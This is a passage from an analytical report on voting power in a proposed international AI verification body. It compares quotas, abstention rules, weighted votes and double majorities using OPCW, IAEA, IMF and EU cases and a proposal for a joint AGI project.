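The Chinese bloc, which is smaller, gains more from a higher quota. When the quota rises from eight votes (a simple majority) to ten (two-thirds), the Chinese bloc's blocking power rises by 46 percentage points and its capture power falls by less than four. The US bloc gains 32 points of blocking power but loses 28 points of capture power. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist on two-thirds. Washington's choice would depend on whether it cared more about blocking a hostile director or installing a friendly one.

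The capture figures overstate both blocs' ability to get their way. In 62 of the US bloc's 69 swings at a quota of ten, the Chinese bloc also votes yes, so both sides accept the candidate. The six non-aligned states can vote in 64 ways. If the Chinese bloc votes no, the US bloc wins in 42 of these at a simple majority, 7 at two-thirds and none at three-quarters. If the US bloc votes no, the Chinese bloc wins in 22, 1 and none. Neither bloc could therefore expect to force its own candidate through under a two-thirds rule.

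### One seat more or less

A regional election or a change of government could easily move one seat between groups. In the next table, the size of the US bloc varies, the Chinese bloc stays at four, and non-aligned states fill the remaining seats.

| US bloc | Non-aligned states | US blocking power at 10 votes | Chinese blocking power at 10 votes | US blocking power at 8 votes | Chinese blocking power at 8 votes |
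|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seats | 7 | 88% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 seats | 6 | 97% | 80% | 66% | 34% |
| 6 seats | 5 | 100% | 68% | 81% | 19% |

Under a two-thirds majority, six votes are enough to block a candidate, so a sixth seat gives the US bloc a veto. A seventh would add no blocking power but would make it easier to elect a candidate. The US bloc's capture power rises more steadily, from 32 to 37 to 42 percent.

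The Chinese bloc loses power in every row even though it keeps its four seats, because each new American partner is a state that Beijing could previously have won over for a particular vote. The loss is larger at a simple majority, where two extra American seats reduce Chinese blocking power from 50 to 19 percent. The founding negotiations over who sits on the council would therefore probably be harder under a simple majority than under a two-thirds rule.

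An analyst can trust the two-thirds results much more than the simple-majority results when it is unclear whether one state belongs in the US bloc. The bloc's blocking power is still close to 90 percent or above at two-thirds, but it could be anywhere from 50 to 81 percent at a simple majority.

### What an abstention is worth

All these figures assume that every state votes yes or no, or that an abstention counts as a no. A rule of two-thirds of votes cast requires at least two yes votes for each no. We can score this by giving each yes one point, each no minus two and each abstention zero. The candidate wins if the total is zero or more and at least one state has voted yes. An opponent who abstains instead of voting no therefore raises the total by two, while a supporter who abstains instead of voting yes lowers it by one.

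In the example council, abstentions help the US bloc more than the Chinese bloc. If the Chinese bloc opposes a candidate, the US bloc needs three non-aligned votes instead of five when the other three non-aligned states abstain. Abstentions don't help the Chinese bloc in the same way. It needs ten votes in favour to overcome the US bloc's five against, so it always needs all six non-aligned states.

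Under a simple majority of votes cast, a one-seat lead can decide the outcome. If all six non-aligned states abstain, the US bloc wins by five votes to four and can appoint or dismiss a director with a third of the council's seats. A simple majority of all members would require three more votes. Abstaining is an obvious choice for a small government that wants to offend neither Washington nor Beijing, so treaty drafters should expect frequent abstentions.

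### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW used both kinds of rule within about a month during the American campaign to remove José Bustani in 2002. The United States accused him of financial mismanagement and ill-considered initiatives, but his defenders thought it really objected to his independence from American wishes.

The United States first took a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. The motion received 17 votes in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions and one member absent, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). It failed under the Council's all-members rule, 11 votes short of the 28 it needed, as OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2002) records, although Disarmament Diplomacy describes it as carried.

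The United States then asked for a special session of the full Conference, where only yes and no votes count towards a two-thirds majority. Gordon Vachon, Bustani's special assistant, had argued that dismissal would take two-thirds of the whole membership, or 97 votes from the 145 members at the time.

On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) confirms these figures and lists the states in each group. China, Russia and Bustani's own country, Brazil, voted against, and France abstained. Only 55 states voted yes or no, so the motion needed 37 votes for a two-thirds majority and received 11 more than that.

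If abstentions had counted as refusals, the motion's 48 votes would have been 49 percent of 98, which is less than a simple majority and 18 votes short of the 66 it needed. The 48 votes came from 33 percent of all members.

The abstaining states could have saved Bustani. If 18 of them had voted no, the result would have been 48 to 25, just under two-thirds in favor. If about 40 had walked out, the Conference would have lost its quorum of 73. They were probably not all indifferent, and some may have wanted Bustani to stay but not enough to oppose the United States openly. Abstaining would have been enough to protect him under the Council's rule, but not under the Conference's.

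Thirteen of the 113 states that attended the special session do not appear in the voting record, even as absent. The most likely explanation is unpaid contributions, since the Conference had a list of members two years in arrears. Disarmament Diplomacy reports that several states paid their arrears in the last days or hours before the vote, so an analyst modelling the vote a week earlier would have had the wrong list of voters.

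Abstentions are still common at the OPCW. FDD (2021) counted 27 member states that actively sided with Russia in votes and 38 that frequently abstained. If abstentions counted as refusals, these 65 states would be just enough to block a decision in a conference of 193. But abstentions don't count, so if the 38 abstained and everyone else voted, blocking would take 52 votes against, far more than the 27 that sided with Russia.

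### The abstention that elected Yukiya Amano

One abstention decided the 2009 contest between Yukiya Amano and Abdul Samad Minty in the IAEA's Board of Governors. On 2 July, Amano led by 23 votes to 12 in three successive ballots, each time one vote short of the 24 needed. The Board then held a yes-or-no vote on Amano alone. He again received 23 votes, but one governor abstained, which reduced the number needed to 23 (World Nuclear News, *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership*, 2009).

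The abstention came from a state that had backed Minty, according to the US Mission in Vienna's leaked diplomatic cable *IAEA/DG Race* (2009). This mattered because an opponent's move from no to abstaining raised Amano's score on the points system from minus one to plus one.

An earlier attempt in March had failed, also with one abstention. Amano received 22 votes in favour and 12 against, one short of the 23 needed, according to another cable, US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG* (2009). A yes vote from the abstaining governor would not have elected him, because with all 35 votes cast he would have had 23 votes and needed 24. He needed one of the twelve opponents to change their vote. Even an abstention would have been enough, since 22 of 33 votes is exactly two-thirds.

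| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Needed: two-thirds of votes cast | Needed: two-thirds of all members | Result under the rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Council, March 2002 | 17 | 5 | 18 | 15 | 28 | Failed (all members) |
| OPCW Conference, April 2002 | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37 | 97 | Passed (votes cast) |
| IAEA Board, March 2009 | 22 | 12 | 1 | 23 | 24 | Failed (votes cast) |
| IAEA Board, July 2009 | 23 | 11 | 1 | 23 | 24 | Passed (votes cast) |

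Under the other rule, the same votes would have produced a different result in three of these four cases. Governments might have voted differently, though, if they had known that abstentions would count another way.

### Games with three choices

*Ternary Voting Games* (Machover and Felsenthal, 1997) extends the standard voting game by letting each voter abstain as well as vote yes or no. A ternary game specifies the result for every way the voters can divide among these three choices. A voter's power still depends on how often changing its vote would change the result, but a voter can now change its vote in more ways.

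Felsenthal and Machover (2002) argue in *Models and reality* that researchers had been misdescribing real voting rules to make them fit the two-choice model. One of their examples is the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can abstain without vetoing a proposal. The usual count of winning coalitions treats that abstention as a veto.

With two blocs and six non-aligned states, the example council has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible divisions. Suppose that each bloc and each non-aligned state is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain. If the quota is two-thirds of all members, a candidate wins in 693 divisions, or 10.6 percent. If it is two-thirds of votes cast, a candidate wins in 2,217, or 33.8 percent. Without abstentions, both rules give 27.7 percent. A council that expects many abstentions could therefore triple its chance of appointing somebody by requiring two-thirds of votes cast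 instead of two-thirds of all members.

The choice of rule also affects how openly a great power must oppose a candidate to block them. In divisions where a candidate wins with the Chinese bloc's support under the votes-cast rule, a no vote from the bloc would have defeated the candidate 96 percent of the time, but an abstention would have done so only 33 percent of the time. Under the all-members rule, either one would have been enough 98 percent of the time. China or the United States could block a candidate under that rule without going on record against anyone.

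The model's weak point is the one-third probability it assigns to abstaining. Machover concedes in *Response to Braham and Steffen* that there is no good conceptual reason for this figure and that it seems unrealistically high. Yes and no are symmetric, so it makes sense to give them equal probabilities, but abstention is not symmetric with either. In the votes on Bustani and Amano, the abstention rate ranged from 3 percent on the IAEA's Board to 45 percent on the OPCW's Council. An analyst can instead set the probability of abstaining to *p*, give yes and no a probability of (1 − *p*)/2 each, and report results for several values of *p*.

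Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen proposed a different model, in which a voter first decides whether to take part and then chooses yes or no. Machover regards both models as legitimate. Braham and Steffen's model seems to fit states that stay away better, while the three-choice model seems better for states that attend and abstain. The difference matters when attendance is low, because a state that is present but abstains usually counts towards the quorum and an absent one does not.

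### Different quotas for appointment and removal

In a removal vote, blocking power measures how well a bloc can protect the director, and capture power measures how well it can get the director dismissed. If the example council needs ten votes for both appointment and removal, each side would find it very hard to install a partisan director, but also very hard to remove a director the other side wanted to keep.

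A treaty can set separate quotas for appointing and removing the director. The most dangerous combination is a simple majority to appoint and two-thirds to remove, because either side would have to win only one close vote and could then keep its director until the end of the term. The US bloc could install its candidate with three non-aligned votes and then protect that director with one, since six votes block a dismissal. The Chinese bloc would need four non-aligned votes to install a director and two to protect one.

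Reversing the quotas makes the post harder to capture but the director easier to dismiss. A candidate would need ten votes to take office, and eight could dismiss them later. Bustani's case shows how quickly support can disappear, since the members had renewed the appointment by acclamation in May 2000. However, the states that dismissed a director would still need ten votes to choose the next one, so they could create a vacancy more easily than fill it. When Bustani left, the OPCW had no candidates for the post. The Conference wanted a successor by 10 June, but the Council did not recommend Rogelio Pfirter until 16 July.

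Lane infers from the wide use of qualified majorities that governments value the power to block more than the power to act. That preference makes more sense for appointments than for removals, because blocking an appointment leaves room for a better candidate.

For the example council, a reasonable compromise would be ten votes to appoint and nine to remove. If the Chinese bloc objected, the US bloc would need four non-aligned states to dismiss a director, and if the US bloc objected, the Chinese bloc would need five. Both quotas should be shares of all members, because otherwise abstentions could let a small group of states dismiss the director, as happened in 2002.

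## Weighted votes and double majorities

The United States and China would have most of the data centres that an AI verification body inspects, so either might refuse to have the same vote on the body's director as a state with no large data centres. The usual solution is weighted voting. Each state gets a share of the votes based on a measure such as its budget contribution, and a candidate needs a set share of the total.

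Under such a rule, a state with a share *w* of the votes has a veto if *w* > 1 − *q*, where *q* is the quota, because the other states' combined share, 1 − *w*, is then too small to reach the quota. A veto requires more than one third of the votes at a two-thirds quota, and more than 15 percent at an 85 percent quota. If the quota is more than half, a state whose share reaches it is a dictator.

### What the weights could rest on

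Weighting votes by UN budget contributions would give the two countries almost equal votes. For 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and China 20.004 percent, according to the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*. The UN charges no member more than 22 percent, as Pew Research Center (2025) explains, and it has always assessed the United States at the maximum rate. The UN bases its rates on national income, then makes allowances for debt and low income per head, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*.

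A treaty would have to specify whether votes depend on what a state owes or what it pays. The United States paid nothing towards the UN regular budget in 2025, and its unpaid bills reached nearly $2.2 billion, according to the Better World Campaign. If votes had depended on payments, it would have had no votes that year. If they depended on the amount owed, a government could withhold money from a director it disliked and keep its full vote.

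Weighting votes by computing power would heavily favour the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report from Taipei. The same report puts China's share at about 18 percent if each chip counts equally, which is higher than its share of computing power because Chinese chips are weaker on average. Counting by owner instead of location gives China a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025.

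Weights based on computing power would also reward states for declaring their chips. That could help inspectors, since a government that hid a data centre would give up votes. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Beijing could claim votes for those chips only by admitting it had them. But the weights would also reward states for building more computing capacity, which is awkward if the agreement is meant to limit it.

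Population would favour China, which has about 17 percent of the world's people. The United States has about 4 percent. If every country were a member, the three bases would give these results:

| Basis for the votes | United States | China | At a two-thirds quota | At an 85 percent quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | 22% | 20% | Neither has a veto | Both have a veto |
| AI computing power added since 2022, by location | 72% | 10% | The United States is a dictator | Only the United States has a veto |
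| Population | 4% | 17% | Neither has a veto | Only China has a veto |

Small changes in the voting weights or the quota can give a state a veto or take it away. If votes were weighted by UN budget shares and the quota were 80 percent, China would have a veto by 0.004 of a percentage point, and could lose it the next time the UN revised those shares. If the negotiators want a state to have a veto, it would be safer to name that state in the treaty.

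### The example council with weighted votes

In a weighted version of the example council, the United States has 28 percent of the votes and its four partners have 5 percent each, so the US side has 48 percent. China has 19 percent and its three partners 3 percent each, which gives the Chinese side 28 percent. The six non-aligned states have 4 percent each.

If the two sides vote as blocs and the quota is two-thirds of the weight, a candidate can win in two ways:

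- With both blocs, which have 76 percent together. It doesn't matter how the six non-aligned states vote, so there are 64 such coalitions.
- With the US side and at least five non-aligned states, which have at least 68 percent. There are 6 + 1 = 7 such coalitions.

The US side has a veto because all the others together have only 52 percent. The Chinese side has a swing in 57 of the 64 coalitions that contain both blocs. In the other seven, at least five non-aligned states also vote yes. The Chinese side's blocking power is therefore 57/71, or 80 percent.

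The same count at other quotas gives:

| Quota, as a share of the weight | Winning coalitions (of 256) | Blocking power, US side | Blocking power, Chinese side | Capture power, US side | Capture power, Chinese side | Non-aligned states the two sides need if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 128 | 98% | 2% | 98% | 2% | None |
| Two-thirds | 71 | 100% | 80% | 38% | 31% | None |
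| Three-quarters | 64 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% | None |
| 85 percent | 42 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | Three |

Under a simple majority, the US side needs only one other voter, while the Chinese side needs all six non-aligned states to win without the US side. The Chinese side has two swings, the same number as each non-aligned state, although it has seven times as many votes. One more partner with 4 percent of the votes would make the US side a dictator, able to win every vote alone. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept this rule.

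At a two-thirds threshold, the results of weighted voting look almost the same as those under the rule of ten votes out of fifteen. Both rules have 71 winning coalitions. The only differences are that weighted voting removes the coalition of the Chinese side and all six non-aligned states, and adds the coalition of the two sides alone.

That added coalition gives the two powers joint control. If the United States and China agreed and their partners followed, they could appoint or remove a director without any other state's votes. A director who reported breaches in both countries could lose the job even if all six non-aligned states objected. Coleman's measures don't show this danger because they describe one voter at a time. An analyst has to check for it separately by adding the two sides' votes and comparing the total with the quota.

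Raising the quota to three-quarters makes things worse for the non-aligned states. Each side then has a veto, and the two together still have enough votes to win. The non-aligned states have 24 percent of the votes but, like Luxembourg before 1973, no swings. The fifteen-member council then works like the council of two in the MIRI draft. The two sides need votes from non-aligned states only if the quota is above 76 percent.

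If every state votes separately, neither great power has a veto at a two-thirds threshold, but the United States can block a candidate with the help of China or any two other states. It has a swing in 7,185 of the 7,213 winning coalitions, so its blocking power is 99.6 percent, compared with 88 percent for China. At an 85 percent threshold, the United States and China can each veto a candidate alone, since they hold 28 and 19 percent of the vote and blocking takes just over 15 percent. Only 565 of the 32,768 coalitions then win, or 1.7 percent, and each great power's capture power is also below 2 percent.

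### The IMF and the choice of quota

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has weighted votes by financial contribution since the 1940s. The Americans wanted major decisions to require an 80 percent majority, which would give them a veto with their 33 percent of the votes. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that the rule would reduce American power to make changes as much as it would increase American power to stop them, but the Americans prevailed. In 1969 the IMF raised the requirement to 85 percent so that the United States could contribute less and keep its veto.

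Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, tested Keynes's point with the votes of 1999, when the United States had 17.6 percent and Japan 6.3 percent. These are some of the results for the Board of Governors, on which every member sits:

| Quota | Power to act | Blocking power, United States | Capture power, United States | Blocking power, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
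| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 17% |
| 55% | 36% | 92% | 52% | 25% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 41% |
| 65% | 10% | 99.8% | 11% | 61% |
| 75% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% | 93% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% |

Raising the required majority above 60 percent gives the United States almost no additional blocking power, while its capture power falls almost to zero. At 85 percent, Japan has no formal veto, but it can block nearly as often as the United States can. Leech concludes that the fund should decide everything by simple majority, and that the United States should support this if it wants more influence.

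Washington might reasonably disagree, because the 2 percent of cases that it cannot block at a quota of 60 percent could include the one it cares about most. A veto protects it even when every other member is on the other side. The figures for high quotas also assume that 178 members vote independently, each with an equal chance of voting yes or no, which understates how often they would broadly agree. Keynes's argument still applies to an AI body, though. A quota high enough to protect the United States from a hostile director would also let many others block the director it wanted.

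Leech also calculated the votes that would give each member the power it should have. For the United States to have 17.6 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index, it would need 14 percent of the votes under a simple majority, but almost 70 percent at a quota of 85 percent.

Because votes are hard to renegotiate, Petróczy kept them fixed and looked for the quota that brings each member's power closest to its share of the votes. With the IMF's present 191 members, that quota is 58 or 59 percent, depending on how one measures the distance. The United States has 16.5 percent of the votes and China has 6.1 percent. Under a simple majority, the United States has 23.3 percent of the power and China has 5.5 percent. At 85 percent, each has 2.9 percent. At 58 percent, the United States has 16.9 percent of the power, but only 26 percent of coalitions win, compared with about half under a simple majority.

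An AI body should not simply copy this number, because a seemingly neutral rule that matches power to votes can still favour one side. In the example council with two blocs, power matches votes most closely at quotas above 60 and up to 64 percent. At those quotas, the US side has 46 percent of the power, the Chinese side 22 percent and each non-aligned state 5 percent. But the US side also has a veto, while the Chinese side's blocking power is only 49 percent, compared with 80 percent at a two-thirds quota.

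There is a shortcut for finding the best quota, which is to square each member's share of the votes, add the squares, take the square root, add one and halve the result. Petróczy prints the formula without the squares, but the 61 percent reported for the IMF matches the version with them. Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018), in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, give an equivalent formula for the "Jagiellonian compromise", a proposal to weight EU members' votes by the square root of population. (On that basis China would have about twice as many votes as the United States, instead of four times as many.)

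The shortcut fails in the example council. It gives a quota of 78 percent, at which each bloc has 48 percent of the power and the six non-aligned states have less than 1 percent each. It seems to work only with many voters, none of which has too much weight, so a small council needs a direct count.

### Adding a headcount

A double majority requires a candidate to win the support of enough members, and those members must together hold enough voting weight. Academics have proposed this rule for the IMF, and the EU already uses it. In an AI verification body, it could give the great powers extra weight without letting them ignore the other members.

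The effect depends on where the treaty sets the two quotas. With the two sides voting as blocs, the example council gives:

| Rule | Winning coalitions (of 256) | Blocking power, US side | Blocking power, Chinese side | Non-aligned states the two sides need if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of members | 71 | 97% | 80% | One |
| Two-thirds of weight | 71 | 100% | 80% | None |
| Two-thirds of members and half the weight | 71 | 97% | 80% | One |
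| Two-thirds of members and two-thirds of weight | 70 | 100% | 80% | One |

Requiring half the weight as well as ten members does not change which coalitions win, because even the lightest ten-member coalition, the Chinese side and all six non-aligned states, has 52 percent of the weight. Negotiators could offer the weight requirement to a government that wanted its size recognised, and the other members would lose no voting power.

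The offer would be worth more if the blocs broke up. If every state voted separately, 374 of the 4,944 coalitions with at least ten members would fail the test. The United States and China have 47 percent between them, so they could stop a candidate with one American partner or one non-aligned state. If only the headcount applied, they would need four other states.

Requiring two-thirds of both the weighted votes and the members gives the US side a veto, because the others have only 52 percent of the weight. It also ends joint control by the US and Chinese sides, because together they have only nine members and need ten.

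A second test can only add ways to block, because a candidate must pass both tests and any group that could block under one of them still can. The six non-aligned states hold 24 percent of the weight, which is too little to block under the weight test, but they can block under the headcount because six opponents leave only nine supporters. The US side can block by weight but not by headcount, so under the combined rule either group can block alone.

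Coleman's percentages can hide this. The combined rule lowers the Chinese side's blocking power from 80.3 percent under the weight test alone to 80.0 percent, even though the Chinese side can still block in every way it could before. The percentage is the share of winning coalitions in which the Chinese side has a swing, and it falls because the combined rule removes one of those swing coalitions from both the swings and the total.

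To make appointments easier, drafters would have to let a candidate win by passing either test instead of both.

### The EU Council's double majority

Most decisions of the Council of the European Union need the support of 55 percent of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal takes at least four states, so 24 states can pass one whatever their population.

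In the EU that clause hardly matters. Petróczy and Csató find that it changes only 21 of more than 134 million coalitions from losing to winning. It would matter much more in a body where one state had a veto by weight. If the example council had an 85 percent quota and the same clause, any twelve members could appoint a director, and neither the United States nor China could stop them alone. With every state voting separately, American and Chinese blocking power would each fall from 100 to 72 percent. The clause would not limit the blocs' blocking power, however, because the US side has five members and the Chinese side has four.

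Large EU states generally gain from a higher population quota, and small ones from a higher quota for the number of states. In September 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed setting both quotas at 60 percent but did not examine how this would affect voting power. Petróczy and Csató calculated that the number of states required would rise from 15 to 17, which would strongly favour small countries, and that the share of coalitions that win would fall from 13.2 to 8.4 percent.

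They also found a way to make decisions easier without shifting much power. If the EU required 14 states and 61 percent of the population, 20.8 percent of coalitions would win, and no country would lose more than about 2 percent of its present power on the Shapley–Shubik index. This works because both quotas are lowered together, so the effects on large and small states roughly cancel out.

This would not work in the example council. Lowering both quotas from two-thirds to 60 percent would cut the Chinese side's blocking power from 80 to 49 percent, because the US side could then win with four non-aligned states instead of five. It would also bring back joint control, since nine members would be enough. With only two large voters and six small ones, changing a quota by a few points can shift a lot of power.

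Blocs also make the choice of index more important. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) reports that France and Germany together have 22.3 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index when they vote separately and 18.4 percent when they vote as a bloc. On the Shapley–Shubik index, voting as a bloc raises their share from 31.7 to 41.1 percent. The two indices can also rank voters differently. Banzhaf puts a bloc of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia ahead of Germany, and Shapley–Shubik does the reverse. This cannot happen under a single weighted test, so an analyst of a double majority should check that a ranking holds on both indices.

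When Britain left the EU, the smallest states lost power on the Banzhaf index even though their shares of the seats and the population rose. Kirsch and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the headcount test. Small states get most of their power from that test, and it became easier to pass when the required number of states fell from 16 to 15. If the number had stayed at 16, the small states would have gained power and the large ones would have lost it.

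Rounding would matter in the example council as well. If one non-aligned state left, the two-thirds threshold would still be ten votes, because two-thirds of fourteen is 9.33, which rounds up. Five members could then block a candidate, so the US side would get a veto under the headcount without gaining a seat.

EU governments seem to care most about blocking. Kleinowski (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, reports that negotiators of the EU's voting rules concentrated on which states could together form a blocking minority. Kleinowski also recalculated the usual measures after excluding coalitions that are unlikely because the European Commission considers governments' views before making proposals. Blocking power and the Banzhaf index hardly changed, but the power to initiate action changed a great deal. If candidates for director were screened in a similar way, the blocking figures in this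 section would probably change less than the capture figures.

### Forethought's proposal for a joint AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) combines weighted votes with a headcount. The paper, which the research organisation published in January as work in progress, proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Building AGI is a very different job from verification, but the voting rules are detailed enough to calculate voting power.

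The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on equity. The United States would get 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent in total. Another 10 percent would be for countries that follow the project's rules. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes.

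Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, is a dictator and no other member has any swings.

Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six. If only the founders have votes, the United States has 52 of the 67, or 78 percent. It can meet the vote requirement alone, and the other founders cannot meet it without the United States. To meet the founder requirement, the United States needs at least five of the other eight founders. There are 56 ways to choose five, 28 to choose six, 8 to choose seven and 1 to choose all eight, so there are 93 winning coalitions.

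The United States has a swing in all 93 winning coalitions. Each of the other eight founders has a swing only when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven agree, which happens in 35 coalitions. The total is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373 swings, so the Banzhaf index is 93/373, or 24.9 percent, for the United States and 9.4 percent for each other founder. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the United States is pivotal if at least five of the others join before it. This happens in four of its nine possible positions, so its index is 4/9, or 44.4 percent. The other founders have 6.9 percent each.

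The draft treaty text in the proposal's appendix omits the founders' test, so major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes. If only the founders voted, the United States would be a dictator on major decisions too, and it could remain one for some time. Even if the 10 percent set aside for cooperating countries carried votes, the United States would keep two-thirds of the total until other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity on sale. If every percentage point of equity carried a vote, the United States would fall nearly 15 points short of two-thirds, which is almost exactly what the other eight founders hold together.

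Forethought wants China to be able to join, but not as a founder. Suppose China bought the whole 23 percent, the 10 percent carried no votes, and the eight smaller founders had equal shares. China would have 26 percent of the votes but no power over major decisions, because the United States and any five other founders would already have 61 of the 90 votes, one more than they needed.

The proposal doesn't mention a director, and its lists of major decisions don't include appointing one. If the project had a director, the choice would presumably be an ordinary decision, and the United States could make it alone. The other founders would have to rely on safeguards outside the voting rules. All of them would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, and decrypting its models would require two-thirds of them.

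Forethought justifies the American majority on grounds of feasibility, since the United States would otherwise probably dominate AI without the others. That argument is much weaker for a verification body, because the United States would need China's consent to inspect Chinese data centres, whereas it could build AGI without China. China has no reason to admit inspectors whose director the United States can appoint and dismiss alone.

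## Several candidates and two-stage elections

The calculations so far treat every vote as a yes or no on one person. That suits removal well, because there is only one director, who stays if the proposal to dismiss them fails. A contested appointment is harder to model this way. If China votes against an American-backed candidate, the council might then choose someone China prefers, choose someone China likes even less, or leave the post empty. A yes-or-no game treats all three outcomes as the same failure, although China's vote will depend on which one it expects.

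### Three candidates in the example council

Suppose the example council must choose among a US-backed candidate, a Chinese-backed candidate and a neutral one. The US side and two non-aligned states, seven states in total, rank the US-backed candidate first. The Chinese side and one non-aligned state, five in total, rank the Chinese-backed candidate first. The other three non-aligned states rank the neutral candidate first, and both larger groups rank the neutral candidate second.

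| Procedure | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices) | US-backed 7, Chinese-backed 5, neutral 3 | US-backed candidate |
| Pairwise comparison | Neutral beats US-backed 8 to 7, and Chinese-backed 10 to 5 | Neutral candidate |
| Two-thirds of all members | Neutral 8, US-backed 7, with 10 needed | Nobody |

In its pairwise comparisons, the neutral candidate gets the votes of its own three supporters and of the larger group whose favourite is not in the comparison. Under plurality, it finishes last with the same voter preferences.

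A runoff between the top two candidates would not help the neutral candidate, who would already have been eliminated. The US-backed candidate would win the runoff if at least one of the neutral candidate's three supporters preferred the US-backed candidate to the Chinese-backed one.

The plurality result also depends on states voting for their first choice. If the five states behind the Chinese-backed candidate switched to the neutral candidate, whom they all prefer to the US-backed one, the neutral candidate would win by 8 to 7.

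Under the two-thirds rule, the neutral candidate is two votes short and the US-backed candidate is three short. Either could still win a yes-or-no vote if enough opponents preferred that candidate to an empty post. Each side therefore has a reason to hold out and see whether the other gives in.

More candidates make such deadlocks more likely. If fifteen states each picked one of two candidates at random, one candidate would reach ten votes in 30 percent of ballots. With three candidates, that falls to 2.6 percent. A council with a high quota will usually need several ballots, and some candidates will have to withdraw.

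### Power indices for more than two candidates

Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2020), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, extend the idea of a swing to any number of candidates. With *m* candidates, a voter can rank them in *m*! ways. Kurz and colleagues assign every voter a random ranking, replace one voter's ranking with a different random one, and check whether the winner changes. They then compare the result with what a dictator would score:

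power = chance that the voter's change alters the winner / the same chance for a dictator

When a dictator changes its ranking, the winner changes only if the dictator's first choice does. With three candidates, four of the five alternative rankings have a different first choice, so the divisor is 4/5. A score of 1 means the voter is a dictator, and a score of 0 means it has no influence.

If voters' rankings are independent and all rankings are equally likely, the two-candidate version equals the raw Banzhaf measure. To extend the Shapley–Shubik index, Kurz and colleagues instead assume that every possible count of voters per ranking is equally likely. With two candidates, every split of the votes is then equally likely, as in Straffin's shared-leaning model.

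Their example is a committee of three groups with 6, 5 and 3 votes. If each group in the example council always voted as a bloc, its groups of 7, 5 and 3 would have the same power as these under the procedures below, because in both bodies any two groups can outvote the third and the groups rank in the same order of size.

| Procedure | Seven votes | Five votes | Three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, simple majority | 50% | 50% | 50% |
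| Three candidates, plurality | 67% | 44% | 44% |
| Three candidates, plurality with a runoff | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| Three candidates, pairwise comparison | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Under plurality, the largest group's candidate wins unless the other two groups agree on a different one. With three candidates, the other two groups have the same first choice a third of the time, so the largest group's power is 2/3. With five candidates, its power rises to 4/5. A government that leads the largest group would therefore gain from plurality and from having more candidates, as long as its supporters voted together.

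Plurality also makes any voter with more than half the votes a dictator. A Borda count, in which a voter's first choice among three gets two points and its second choice one, raises that threshold to two-thirds. But *Weighted Committee Games* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2017) found that Borda results can be much more sensitive to voting weights than plurality or pairwise results. The Borda count would thus offer a small state only limited protection in a body with weighted votes.

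These procedures always produce a winner, so the extended indices can't measure a state's power to keep the post empty. The indices also assume that everyone votes honestly. For a two-thirds rule, it may be more useful to work out which candidates a group can force through or keep out whatever the others do. Kurz, Mayer and Napel mention two tools for this in *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019), an earlier version of their paper: Hervé Moulin's veto functions and Bezalel Peleg's effectivity functions. In the example council, any eight states voting together can elect or defeat any candidate under plurality. Under a two-thirds rule, electing a candidate takes ten states and defeating one takes six, however many candidates there are. Counting the states needed for each keeps capture and blocking separate, whereas a single index of influence combines them.

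### Choosing the head of the IMF

The IMF's Executive Board has 24 directors with weighted votes. Since 2016 the rules have let them elect the Managing Director from a shortlist of three "by a majority of the votes cast", although the board aims for consensus. The rules don't specify what happens if no candidate gets more than half. Mayer and Napel asked the IMF and did not get an answer, so *Weighted voting on the IMF Managing Director* (2020) compares plurality, plurality with a runoff, and pairwise comparison.

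Kurz and colleagues simulated 50 million elections with random preferences and measured each director's success, scored as 1 if the director's first choice won, 1/2 if the second choice won and 0 if the third choice won. The United States scored highest under plurality (0.82) and lowest with a runoff (0.80). The order of the voting rules was reversed for every other director. They found the same pattern when they measured influence.

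| Procedure | US influence | Chinese influence | US gets first choice | US gets last choice | China gets first choice | China gets last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70% | 20% | 76% | 12% | 44% | 28% |
| Pairwise comparison | 68% | 21% | 71% | 9% | 43% | 25% |
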